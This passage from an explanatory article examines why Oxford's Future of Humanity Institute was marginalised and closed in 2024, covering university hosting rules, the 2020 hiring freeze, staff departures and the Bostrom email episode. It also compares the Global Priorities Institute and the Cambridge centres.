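# Existential risk research centres in universities: why some have closed or been marginalised

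## What these centres are and how a university houses them

Existential risk research centres are university units whose staff study how humanity might go extinct or suffer another global catastrophe, and how to make that less likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded one of the earliest, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at the University of Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2012. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in 2018, and its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on how to do the most good. Both Oxford institutes have since closed, but the Cambridge centre is still open, inside a larger institute.

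An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, by FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024), uses much the same definition. The second part of the definition covers futures where people survive but never recover, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. "Global catastrophic risk" is a broader term for any risk of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover.

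Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Much of the money and staff in existential risk research has come from this movement. People who study existential risk need not be longtermists or effective altruists. A pandemic that might end civilisation would also kill people alive today, and that alone is enough reason to try to prevent it.

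The table lists the main centres at Oxford and Cambridge, with their status in late 2026. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI, so its subject only partly overlaps with existential risk. The Governance of AI Program was a team within FHI that grew large enough to leave. The two Cambridge centres now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in November 2023.

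| Centre | University | Host unit | Founded | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | Faculty of Philosophy | 2005 | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | Institute for Technology and Humanity | 2012 | Open |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge | Institute for Technology and Humanity | 2016 | Open |
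| Governance of AI Program | Oxford | FHI, in the Faculty of Philosophy | 2017 | Left in 2021; now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | Faculty of Philosophy | 2018 | Closed at the end of July 2025 |

### How a centre differs from a department

Departments have a constitutional standing that centres usually lack. Under the University of Oxford's *Statute VII* (2002), as amended up to 2025, the university has four divisions and twenty-six faculties, one of them Philosophy. A divisional board can add departments if Council, the university's executive body, agrees. The statute has no category for a research centre. A centre therefore sits inside some body that the university does recognise, its host unit, and the host employs the centre's staff and administers its grants. (Strictly, the university is the employer and the party to every contract.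 A faculty acts through officers whom the university has authorised.)

The University of Essex's *Policy and Procedures for Approving and Monitoring Research Institutes and Centres* (2022) describes how a university can house research centres, though Essex hosts none of those in the table. Each centre has a single sponsoring department, even when its members come from several. Academics normally hold their posts in a department rather than a centre, and the head of department manages them. Grant income also goes to the applicant's department, so a centre that wants the money kept for its own work must make that clear at the time of application.

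Centres also appoint staff through their host university. Under the procedure in the University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment*, a panel of existing staff, sometimes with an outside expert, interviews the candidates and recommends one to the head of department. FHI's panels included faculty from outside the institute, and Sandberg recalls that in the early years this limited some research hires to people whose work the wider academic community could understand.

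At the University of Oxford, directing a centre does not by itself give someone the power to sign research contracts or issue contracts of employment. Under the university's *Arranging delegations of authority*, the Director of Research Services, a central officer, signs all research contracts, and even a head of department needs written authority from the personnel office before issuing a contract of employment.

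Who may close a centre depends partly on who pays for it. At Essex, the university's Research Committee reviews centres that have university funding or no funding every three years. If a centre cannot show that its financial or reputational benefits exceed its costs, the committee recommends closure to senior management and Senate. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, Senate normally approves a centre for five years, followed by a review (*Guidelines for the Establishment of Centres and Institutes*, 2024). Griffith University in Australia will close a research unit that no longer suits the university's strategy, and as the rule is worded, this applies even if the unit has met its own objectives.

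Externally funded centres at Essex are outside the three-year cycle, because they already have to satisfy their funders. Once its funding stops, such a centre needs one of the other kinds of status, and Essex wants the proposal for this two years before the money is due to run out.

Permanent posts are rare in centres because they can commit the university to thirty years of salary, which no three-year grant can back. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 3 of 2004* (2004), for example, an associate professor serves up to five years and then becomes eligible for reappointment until retirement. Centres also lack undergraduates, because degrees belong to faculties and a unit with three years of funding cannot safely promise to teach a three-year course.

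A centre's researchers may not have a vote in the faculty that hosts them. At the University of Oxford, posts such as professor, associate professor and departmental lecturer carry faculty membership, but the post of research fellow does not. A research fellow can become a member through a college post, or if a divisional or faculty board admits them. Otherwise, the faculty board may grant them "associate" membership, which does not allow them to vote in faculty board elections or serve on the board.

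The Humanities Board oversees budgets, space and staffing for the humanities faculties, including Philosophy. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), as they stand in 2026, it consists mainly of the faculties' chairs and deputy chairs. Unlike the medical board and the board for the mathematical, physical and life sciences, which each reserve at least one seat for research staff, it reserves none, though it can co-opt up to four extra members. All the divisions are supposed to consider the needs of small units and interdisciplinary work when they plan.

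A university can also house a centre outside its faculties. CSER's earlier home at Cambridge was the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences, and Humanities. The university's ordinances make that centre independent of any faculty or department and place it under the General Board, a university-wide body.

### From a funder's decision to an advertised post

A host university usually has a chance to refuse a grant before the funder decides whether to award it. At the University of Oxford, the budget for every external grant application goes through an internal costing system called X5. Someone with authority in the department has to approve the budget and any deficit (the part of the cost that the funder will not cover). The application cannot go ahead without that approval.

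After a funder approves a grant, there are more steps before the money can be used. The sequence below first follows the Department of Paediatrics' process, as described in the University of Oxford's *Overview of Awarded Grant Management*, and then the university's general hiring procedure. Other departments will differ in detail.

1. The researcher receives the award letter and forwards it to the department's grants office. The host has nothing to decide yet.

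2. The university accepts the award. Research Services, a central office, reviews the contract and signs it. The host has no formal veto at this point in the Oxford sequence, but the University of Southampton also requires the signatures of the head of school and the dean where appropriate, which gives the host a second chance to refuse.

3. The department's grants office checks its original costing against the terms of the award and sends the result to Research Services. The host can delay things here simply by being short of staff.

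4. Research Services creates a project code, and the university's research accountants load the budget onto it. Until this happens the grant exists but nobody can use it. The University of Reading's *Setting up your grant* is blunt on the point: researchers can start spending only when they have a project number.

5. The host authorises the post. Someone writes a business case, the department or division approves it, and the host confirms that the money will last for the whole of the proposed contract. The host's power to refuse is at its plainest here.

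6. The department settles the job description, a central team grades the post, and the department considers whether any current employee at risk of redundancy could fill it. Then the advert appears, normally for two to four weeks. The host can still hold things up over the description or the choice of panel, and the panel's eventual recommendation goes to the head of department.

Gifts go through a different approval process. The University of Oxford can turn down a gift if it would influence the university's decisions, harm its reputation or involve it in anything illegal or unethical, according to its *Donations and research funding*. A Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding handles sensitive cases. For example, gifts from students' close families need the committee's approval, and it can recommend that the university postpone accepting them, according to Oxford's *Policy Governing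 Gifts from Families of Current and Prospective students*.

The time this takes can vary widely. Oxford's good-practice timetable schedules the advert for week 1 and the contract for week 7, but sets no target for the approvals that come before the advert. FHI's administrators counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account within the Faculty of Philosophy, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg tells this as an office joke, and from one side of a quarrel. If the count is roughly right, though, the trouble came after the university's approval, which suggests it lay in steps 3 and 4. The host's grants staff and the university's central offices share that work, and the count does not show which of them was slow.

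Step 5 varies just as much. The University of Oxford's Nuffield Department of Medicine requires approval from human resources, the finance team and the unit's manager before anyone can advertise a post, including a replacement. Under Oxford's *Recruitment Protocol in MPLS*, most posts in the mathematical, physical and life sciences division need no application to the division if outside money covers at least 80% of the cost for the full term.

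A hiring freeze acts at step 5 too, and its effect depends on which posts it covers. On 21 April 2020, Oxford suspended most recruitment to internally funded posts across the university, at first for twelve months. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) exempted research posts in grades 1 to 10 that were wholly funded by external grants. Departments decided on those posts themselves, but were asked to check that the grants were not adding to their own costs. According to the protocol's summary table, new administrative posts had to go to a central panel even when they were externally funded, which would have affected any centre that needed more support staff.

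The Faculty of Philosophy's own freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising also began in 2020. Since the university's rules left grant-funded research posts alone, the faculty seems to have gone further than they required. (The exemption was worded for grants, so posts that FHI paid for out of gifts may have been another matter.)

### Soft money, endowments and teaching

Most of these centres have relied largely on soft money, which means time-limited grants and gifts rather than an endowment or a share of the university's recurring budget. FHI began as a three-year project. Soft money leads almost automatically to fixed-term contracts, because a department must have funding for the full length of a contract before it appoints anyone.

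FHI's leaders also wanted short contracts. They hired people for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30% of them received an offer of an extension. He regards firing as close to impossible at Oxford, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual people and part with those who did not work out. But they also made the institute easier to close, because a host can end a centre whose staff are all on fixed terms without dismissing anyone, by declining to renew their contracts. In late 2023, the Faculty of Philosophy told FHI's remaining staff that it would do this.

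Outside money also brings costs for the host. A project uses offices, payroll, accountants and personnel staff, and these are its indirect costs, or overheads. Oxford calculates a "full economic cost" for each project, which includes a share of these overheads. If a funder pays less than that, the head of the unit has to consider the effect on the unit's overall finances. A large grant can therefore be unwelcome to a small faculty even if it pays every researcher's salary, because the faculty still has to process the hiring. Sandberg says much of FHI's largest grant went unspent because of the freezes and the faculty's limited capacity to process hiring.

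With an endowment, the university invests a capital sum and spends only the return, so the income can support a post indefinitely. But a donor cannot fix a university's interests permanently. Under the University of Oxford's donor charter, if academic priorities change, the university discusses other uses for a restricted gift with the donor or the donor's representative.

Teaching brings in a steadier income than grants do because a new intake of students arrives every year and no single student's decision can remove most of the budget. The university also needs someone to teach the courses it has already admitted people to. Student numbers can fall, but teaching income seldom stops entirely on a fixed date, as grant income does.

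The Cambridge centres have moved in this direction. The Institute for Technology and Humanity runs master's and doctoral programmes, and the University of Cambridge announced plans for more when the institute launched. From 2018, FHI paid scholarships to doctoral students across Oxford, but they were taking degrees in other parts of the university, and the scholarships were an expense for FHI.

### Closure and marginalisation

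A centre is marginalised when it loses most of its capacity without formally closing. Its host may freeze hiring, staff may leave without being replaced, or its director may lose control over fundraising and appointments. FHI was marginalised for several years before it closed in April 2024. According to Sandberg, the hiring freeze came in 2020, the institute's largest team left in 2021, and staff lost the ability to update their own website in 2022. A list of closures would show only the 2024 date.

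Marginalisation is harder to establish than a closing date. People leave for better jobs, and a team may move out of a university because it is thriving. Mergers are especially hard to interpret. CSER now shares an institute with two other centres, which might mean less independence or more security. It has kept its name and has its own director, Sonja Amadae, who is listed with the staff of all three centres on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page. CSER's independence depends on whether she can hire and raise money without the institute's permission, which the page does not show.

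## The Future of Humanity Institute: what insiders and the university say

FHI's closure is well documented, but almost entirely by former staff, in memoirs and interviews. The Faculty of Philosophy has not publicly explained why it stopped the institute from hiring or let the last contracts run out, and the university has issued only short statements that include no reasons.

### Where the evidence comes from

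The longest account is the final report by Sandberg, who worked at FHI from January 2006 until the end. He warns readers at the start that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. In a more personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he added some reflections on the day he handed in his laptop. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, and for *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter of his book about people who try to prevent catastrophes. He also asked the faculty's chair for an interview and sent the university a detailed set of questions. The chair chose not to comment, and the university sent back the statement it had already released. (Asterisk discloses in the article that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that was also FHI's largest donor.)

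Former staff are good witnesses to some things, such as when they lost the ability to hire, how long a grant took to arrive and what their director was like to work for. Their criticisms of the institute are also fairly believable, since most of them were fond of it and had no obvious reason to invent faults.

The insiders are much weaker witnesses to the faculty's motives. Nobody who sat in the faculty's meetings has described them in public, and nobody seems to have published the letter or minute that imposed the freeze. A former researcher told Ough that the faculty wanted to throttle FHI. This is evidence of how the freeze felt inside the institute, and it may also be true, but the researcher did not attend the faculty's meetings.

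### From three researchers to about forty staff

James Martin, a technology entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the money paid for FHI, enough for a few people for three years. Bostrom, already a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, hired three researchers, including Sandberg. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement (using technology to improve human minds and bodies), but catastrophic risk gradually became their main subject.

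FHI had allies inside Oxford in those years. It shared offices in Littlegate House with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had similar interests. The Oxford Martin School, which distributed Martin's money to FHI and other institutes, put their researchers in touch with one another and supported their work with policymakers. Martin, who died in 2013, spoke up for FHI when he visited.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human abilities, became a bestseller and brought the institute attention and donors. Over the next few years FHI built up teams on AI safety, AI governance and biological risks. In 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which paid young researchers to spend two years there. Sandberg estimates that the staff peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic, not including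 interns, summer fellows and visitors. He says Littlegate House was most crowded in October 2019.

In a 2018 poem about FHI's life at Oxford, Bostrom was already complaining of a "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", though he also gave the university's inefficiency some credit for leaving hiding places where something as odd as FHI could grow. In 2019 the staff brainstormed threats to FHI itself. One participant told Ough that many people had proposed some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed the institute in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were piling up.

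### The freeze and the departures

The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closure statement and Sandberg's report, the Faculty of Philosophy imposed it. Ough says the university imposed it in late 2020. Both could be describing the same decision, since the faculty is part of the university and may have needed approval from a higher level. Oxford's general recruitment freeze, which started in April 2020, may also have confused people's memories.

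The published accounts do not show whether the faculty acted alone or senior university officials ordered the freeze. If the faculty acted alone, the freeze looks like a dispute between the faculty and FHI, but if senior officials ordered it, then people with no stake in that dispute had also lost confidence in FHI.

Ough also writes that the freeze came as a shock, which seems slightly inconsistent with the 2019 brainstorm. Perhaps the staff had considered a freeze possible but didn't expect one.

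FHI employed people on short contracts, so it began to shrink as soon as it could no longer replace them. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg admits that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". The Research Scholars Programme could not take new scholars. According to Ough, though, FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the hiring freeze.

FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, a donor, to make the case for more autonomy to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Former staff told Ough that this was poorly received. A faculty might understandably resent being bypassed, and a vice-chancellor might not welcome a donor's advice on how to organise a department.

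Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who was reluctant to invest in communicating with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but set FHI back administratively by about a year. The AI governance team, FHI's largest, also left Oxford in 2021.

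During the pandemic FHI had moved to Trajan House, on the outskirts of the city, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and several similar non-profits. Tanya Singh, who had held several of the senior operations jobs, left in June 2022. By then FHI had the same number of staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator in her place, who covered only a fraction of her hours. (She had sometimes worked 22-hour days, so no single replacement could have covered all of them.)

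Senior staff considered at least four ways to save the institute:

- **A separate chief executive.** Bostrom would have continued to direct the research, and somebody else would have managed the institute. This would have met Cotton-Barratt's main criticism.

- **A move into a college.** Oxford's colleges are self-governing and employ their own staff, so FHI could have left the faculty without leaving Oxford.

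- **A transfer to physics.** FHI held discussions with the physicists about this. Its staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the plan, but Ough reports no evidence beyond the suspicion.

- **Independence.** FHI could have left the university, as its governance team did. The staff valued their connection with Oxford and were reluctant to give it up.

None of these plans went ahead. Ough does not date them precisely or explain why the first two failed. A new chief executive would presumably have needed an exception to the hiring freeze, and a college would have had to take on a unit visibly on bad terms with its current host.

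### The email, the investigation and the closure

In the summer of 2022, many people at Trajan House, including some from FHI, were travelling back and forth to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was based. He was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. FTX collapsed that November, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers. The scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and, to some extent, that of FHI.

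Two months later, in January 2023, Bostrom had a scandal of his own. He learned that somebody was searching the archives of the Extropians, an online mailing list about future technology, and he published an email he had sent to the list in 1996, aged 23. In it he gave, as an example of blunt speech, a sentence calling Black people less intelligent than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to describe how he expected others to hear it.

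In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, Bostrom repudiated the email and said he had first apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. But he left it to experts to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability, and he also discussed eugenics. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member told Ough it was "insensitive".

According to The College Fix, a university representative told a reporter that the university and the faculty were investigating and condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". The university suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing anything connected with FHI. His staff wanted to know where the institute stood, but Ough heard that the university would not discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director.

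On 10 August 2023, Oxford's investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work. Later that year, the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. Sandberg deposited his final report in Oxford's research archive on 12 April, and FHI closed on 16 April.

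Oxford's press office issued at least two statements. The Oxford Times printed one, in which a spokesperson said that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The student newspaper Cherwell printed another in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in which a spokesperson called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted his account. He said he also asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said no.

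Toby Ord, one of FHI's longest-serving philosophers, said in a eulogy at an Oxford pub that the institute's closure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. Former staff and outside commentators have offered at least five explanations, and the order of events helps to sort them.

### Obstruction by the faculty

Every former staff member Ough interviewed for his article believed that the freeze and the measures around it were designed to throttle their work. The best evidence for this is that the faculty's freeze seems to have gone further than the university's rules required. Sandberg gives no date for the grant that involved 308 emails, so it is unclear from that example whether the paperwork got worse before or after the freeze.

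Some of what FHI's staff experienced looks more like ordinary slowness. Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave, and he wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university could not easily accept it, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. Kulveit found this frustrating, but he told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and did not claim that anybody had tried to stop him.

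Bostrom's description of the faculty is also partly about habit. In his view, philosophers hire somebody to teach ancient philosophy, wait forty years for that person to retire, and then hire somebody else to teach it. FHI changed its research topics every few years and wanted to hire quickly, so the faculty could frustrate it without meaning any harm.

The ban on fundraising may have been hostile, but a faculty that could not keep up with FHI's existing grants would also have had a practical reason to refuse new ones, since each grant brings more posts to fill and more accounts to keep. It is harder to explain why the faculty did not let FHI use some of its unspent money to pay for more administrators. In 2020 the university's recruitment freeze may have been part of the reason, since it restricted new administrative posts too. That explanation is probably weaker for the summer of 2022,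 when Singh left and the faculty sent a part-timer.

Former staff, mostly speaking anonymously, suggest motives for the hostility such as jealousy or personal grudges, but these are guesses. Several people told Ough that relations got worse in 2018, when the faculty's chair changed. But FHI also received its largest grant and launched the Research Scholars Programme that year, so the faculty's workload would have grown whoever was chair.

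### The institute's neglect of university relations

FHI's staff have also blamed themselves. In the "Where we failed" section of the final report, Sandberg writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with its faculty. He adds that "several times we made serious missteps" in dealing with other parts of the university, because FHI misjudged how people would take its messages. He gives no examples, and the ones Ough collected are minor. The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI also once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill.

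None of this would close an institute by itself, but it suggests why the faculty's administrators might have had little goodwill towards FHI by the time it needed a favour.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run FHI from 2011 and later became the first executive director of CSER, makes the same criticism more bluntly. Ough quotes him as writing that in his time "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." When he arrived, his new colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the man once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the proper process or warned the right person. Its habit of doing neither had been making a great deal of extra work for the administrator. After the meetings began, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet its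 deadlines.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing his own success, and he suspects that both sides later became too entrenched for the same approach to work. Still, his is the only detailed account of somebody trying to repair the relationship, and a monthly meeting takes little effort.

Other witnesses from later years describe the same weakness. Cotton-Barratt's letter is the clearest case, since he wrote it while FHI was still open and did not intend the faculty to see it. Singh told Ough that in five years, including periods as Bostrom's executive assistant, she knocked on his office door only seven or eight times because he hated interruptions. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who has become a critic of the field, called his leadership autocratic. She thought his stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political setting.

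The neglect was partly deliberate. Bostrom wanted to protect his researchers from the distractions of academic life, and FHI did not require them to teach. Sandberg, in his advice to anyone who wants to build another FHI, lists organisational politics among the things the institute deliberately played down, but warns successors not to ignore it. The administrative work still had to be done, and it fell on FHI's operations staff and, when they could not or would not do it, on the faculty.

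Some people at FHI may also have felt disdain for university administrators. In a tribute that Sandberg reprints, Bostrom praises FHI's operations staff by contrasting them with "the typical university administrators". If people at FHI talked like this while the institute was open, the university's administrators may well have noticed.

FHI's bad relations plausibly did little damage while it was small, but left it with few supporters when its growth began to strain the faculty. This would explain why the freeze came in 2020, which neglect alone cannot, because by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account neglect was already a problem in 2011. Cotton-Barratt's letter cannot have caused the freeze, since he wrote it afterwards.

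### An institute too large for its host

Sandberg's short answer in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* is that FHI closed because it did not fit the administrative culture around it. He compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where colourful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. It could either be exposed or widen the hole, which would upset the neighbours.

Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it. He gives no figure for the faculty, and the claim is hard to believe as a count of academics, because Oxford has one of the largest philosophy faculties in the world. It may be true of a narrower measure, such as research grants or staff on fixed-term contracts, and those are the measures that matter for an administrative office. A permanent lecturer might need one appointment process in thirty years, while FHI's forty staff,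 on contracts of two or three years, would have needed perhaps fifteen or twenty new contracts or extensions every year.

Sandberg admits that FHI's informal early management stopped working as the institute grew, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace it with something better. The institute therefore had a weak internal structure while it was sending a growing volume of work to a faculty with a small office.

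This explanation fits the early dates better than any other. FHI grew fastest between about 2017 and 2019, Bostrom remembers the new rules arriving in 2019 or 2020, and the freeze followed. The explanation also matches the reason Bostrom says the university eventually gave him.

This explanation fits the later events less well. By June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size, and the faculty had managed an institute of that size before. If the number of staff had been the whole problem, the faculty could have relaxed the freeze then and let FHI continue as a smaller unit. Instead it kept the freeze and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. Either the faculty had less capacity than before, or it no longer wanted to use its capacity on FHI.

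The university's stated reason is also partly circular. FHI's operations staff had done much of the institute's management, and the freeze made them difficult to replace. Singh's departure left a large gap that the faculty only partly filled. The shortage of "operational bandwidth" in 2024 was therefore to some degree a result of the 2020 freeze, although the original shortage may have been real.

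### Disagreement over what counts as good work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had little regard for FHI. By the end, most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers. The Oxford Times quotes a statement in which Bostrom mentioned this and spoke of "a pressure to conform" followed by "death by bureaucracy".

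The disagreement existed from the start, but it sharpened as FHI's funding changed. In the early years FHI depended on funders who expected specific work (a reinsurance company paid it to study risks in the insurance business), and it felt obliged to produce papers that other academics would recognise. Later grants came with fewer conditions, and FHI made less effort to look like a normal research group. This change came a few years before the freeze, so the timing is consistent with this explanation.

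Ough suggests that philosophy also made FHI impatient. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that every delay in settling the universe could prevent an astronomical number of happy lives, and Ough thinks people who accept this would see inefficiency as a serious wrong. I doubt the argument did much to worsen relations with administrators.

The same paper concludes that preventing extinction matters far more than speed, so it gives little support to objections about paperwork. Kulveit's complaint about pandemic forecasts is a better example of delay doing harm.

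It is unclear how much the disagreement mattered. A faculty that admired FHI's work might have tolerated the forgotten SIM card and found FHI the administrators it needed, but no published document shows the faculty rejecting FHI's research or citing its quality as a reason for the freeze. Both of the university's statements on the closure credit FHI with an important contribution to its field, though a press office would probably write that whatever the faculty thought of the research.

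Within four months of the closure, according to Ough, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the faculty that had housed the institute, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Its staff were entirely new, and it drew much more on classical philosophy than the institute had. This suggests that the faculty was willing to house research on the future of AI when the approach was more familiar and the researchers were different, but it is unclear which of the two made the difference.

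### Scandal

Press coverage of the closure often mentioned FTX and the email. Cherwell's report, for example, covered both, as well as the accusation by Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, that FHI's work amounted to "eugenics on steroids". Readers could easily conclude that Oxford closed FHI out of embarrassment.

The freeze began in 2020, about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before Bostrom published the email, so neither event could have started FHI's troubles. By January 2023 FHI had already lost its largest team, the head of its scholars programme and its most senior administrator. Ó hÉigeartaigh was working with Oxford in 2022 to find a way out for the institute, so people at the university already knew it was in serious difficulty.

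Scandal could still have affected how FHI ended. The faculty decided in late 2023, after both episodes, not to renew the contracts. The suspension also did practical damage, whatever anyone thought of the email. For several months, when the institute had no time to spare, the university would discuss FHI's future with only one person, whom it had forbidden to work on FHI. A college or department considering taking FHI in would have had a new reason to hesitate.

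FTX's collapse probably mattered less inside Oxford, since FHI already had money it could not spend. It may have done more harm to the plan to leave, because an independent institute would have needed donors, and one of the most enthusiastic could no longer give.

The university's denial that the email played any part deserves only limited weight. The public account of it comes from Bostrom, who has an interest in its being true. The university also had an interest in giving that answer, because it had cleared him in August 2023 and could hardly cite the same email as grounds for closing his institute a few months later. But even without a scandal, the freeze and the expiry of every contract would have emptied FHI within a few years. Bostrom had expected the faculty to let it "bleed out", and he told Ough that the closure came as a relief.

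## Other centres in the same Oxford faculty

FHI was one of three large research centres in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, along with GPI and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had been in Littlegate House with FHI. All three relied on the faculty to employ their staff, so its general rules and habits should have affected them all. If one centre could hire while another could not, the reason must be at least partly that the centres differed or that the faculty regarded them differently.

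The faculty was also larger than some accounts of FHI suggest. It had more than 150 academic members, around 60 of them in permanent posts, according to a Global Priorities Institute job description, *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021). FHI was much smaller, even at its peak.

### A more conventional institute

One of GPI's hardest questions was how to compare very different ways of doing good, such as saving a child from malaria today and reducing the risk of a pandemic centuries from now.

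Michelle Hutchinson, who ran operations for the new institute, GPI, said she hoped it would be the beginnings of effective altruism's academic wing. She was speaking on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017, *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world by shaping the ideas*).

Hutchinson was worried about what happens to movements that neglect universities. Her examples were cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology. Both had a lot of press attention before they had done much of the science, and their supporters tended to be dismissive of academics in neighbouring fields. Those academics then tried to shut them out. Her example of a movement that did better was neoliberalism, a fringe view among economists in the 1940s, whose supporters spent decades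 building it up inside universities. (She was describing its methods and took no position on its merits.)

GPI tried to protect its researchers' academic careers. Hutchinson expected some of its topics to be hard to publish in the best journals, and a young philosopher without such publications has little chance of a permanent job. So GPI asked researchers to spend half their time on its shared agenda and let them spend the rest on anything they liked, including more prestigious topics.

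The 2021 job description follows the same plan. Candidates needed an excellent record in peer-reviewed journals and had to send a sample of their most polished philosophical writing, which didn't have to be on GPI's research topics. GPI also welcomed people who might leave after a year or two for a faculty job elsewhere. The post was for four years, a little longer than the two or three usual at FHI.

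At FHI, Bostrom wanted to free his researchers from academic pressures, while GPI assumed that its researchers would have to satisfy other academics for the rest of their careers.

Even so, GPI had some of the same trouble with Oxford's procedures. In late 2017 the university did not yet recognise it as separate from FHI, which officially employed GPI's first director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Hutchinson said this would delay appointments even when GPI had a candidate and the money. Job adverts were also slow to go out, because several levels of the university had to agree on the pay and wording. The university also had permanent posts without full funding, and preferred people to raise money for those rather than for new ones.

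These complaints resemble those of FHI's staff, but they come from someone who was on good terms with the university. This makes it more likely that much of FHI's early frustration was with Oxford in general.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) found economists especially hard to recruit because they didn't want to work in a philosophy faculty. Hutchinson thought that being in the wrong department, even at an excellent university, could count against someone applying for jobs later. GPI therefore offered the fellowship advertised in *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* in partnership with the Department of Economics, although the Faculty of Philosophy was the employer.

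The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 and closed seven years later. Its founders first planned to call it the Institute for Effective Altruism. They changed the name for several reasons, including that the movement was young and might change its own name within a few years, while an Oxford institute would need a name that could last a hundred years.

### Recruitment during FHI's freeze

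Greaves, who had held posts at two Oxford colleges, directed GPI from 2017 to 2022, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Greaves (2019) reports in *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2019* that GPI began its first full academic year, 2018–19, with two new postdoctoral researchers and chose longtermism as its main subject. She thanked the Faculty of Philosophy, among others, for helping GPI to a "healthy and rapid start". Such thanks are partly a courtesy, so they are weak evidence of good relations.

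GPI's hiring is better evidence. Four more postdoctoral researchers were due to start around October 2020, nearly doubling the research team, according to the *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020* (Greaves, 2020). But those appointments may have been settled before the faculty stopped FHI from hiring, so they don't prove much.

But GPI ran another round that autumn and issued three more contracts. The new philosophers arrived in August 2021, October 2021 and January 2022, and GPI then had 15 full-time researchers. FHI's freeze was still in force when GPI's *Vacancies* page invited applications, due by 10 November 2021, for fellowships starting in September 2022.

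GPI's job description from 2021 lists the Faculty of Philosophy as the department and offers the university's ordinary terms of employment. This makes it unlikely that, as some people online supposed, GPI could hire only because the Forethought Foundation, a non-profit with close links to it, was helping it to get round the faculty.

GPI's recruitment makes several explanations of FHI's freeze less plausible:

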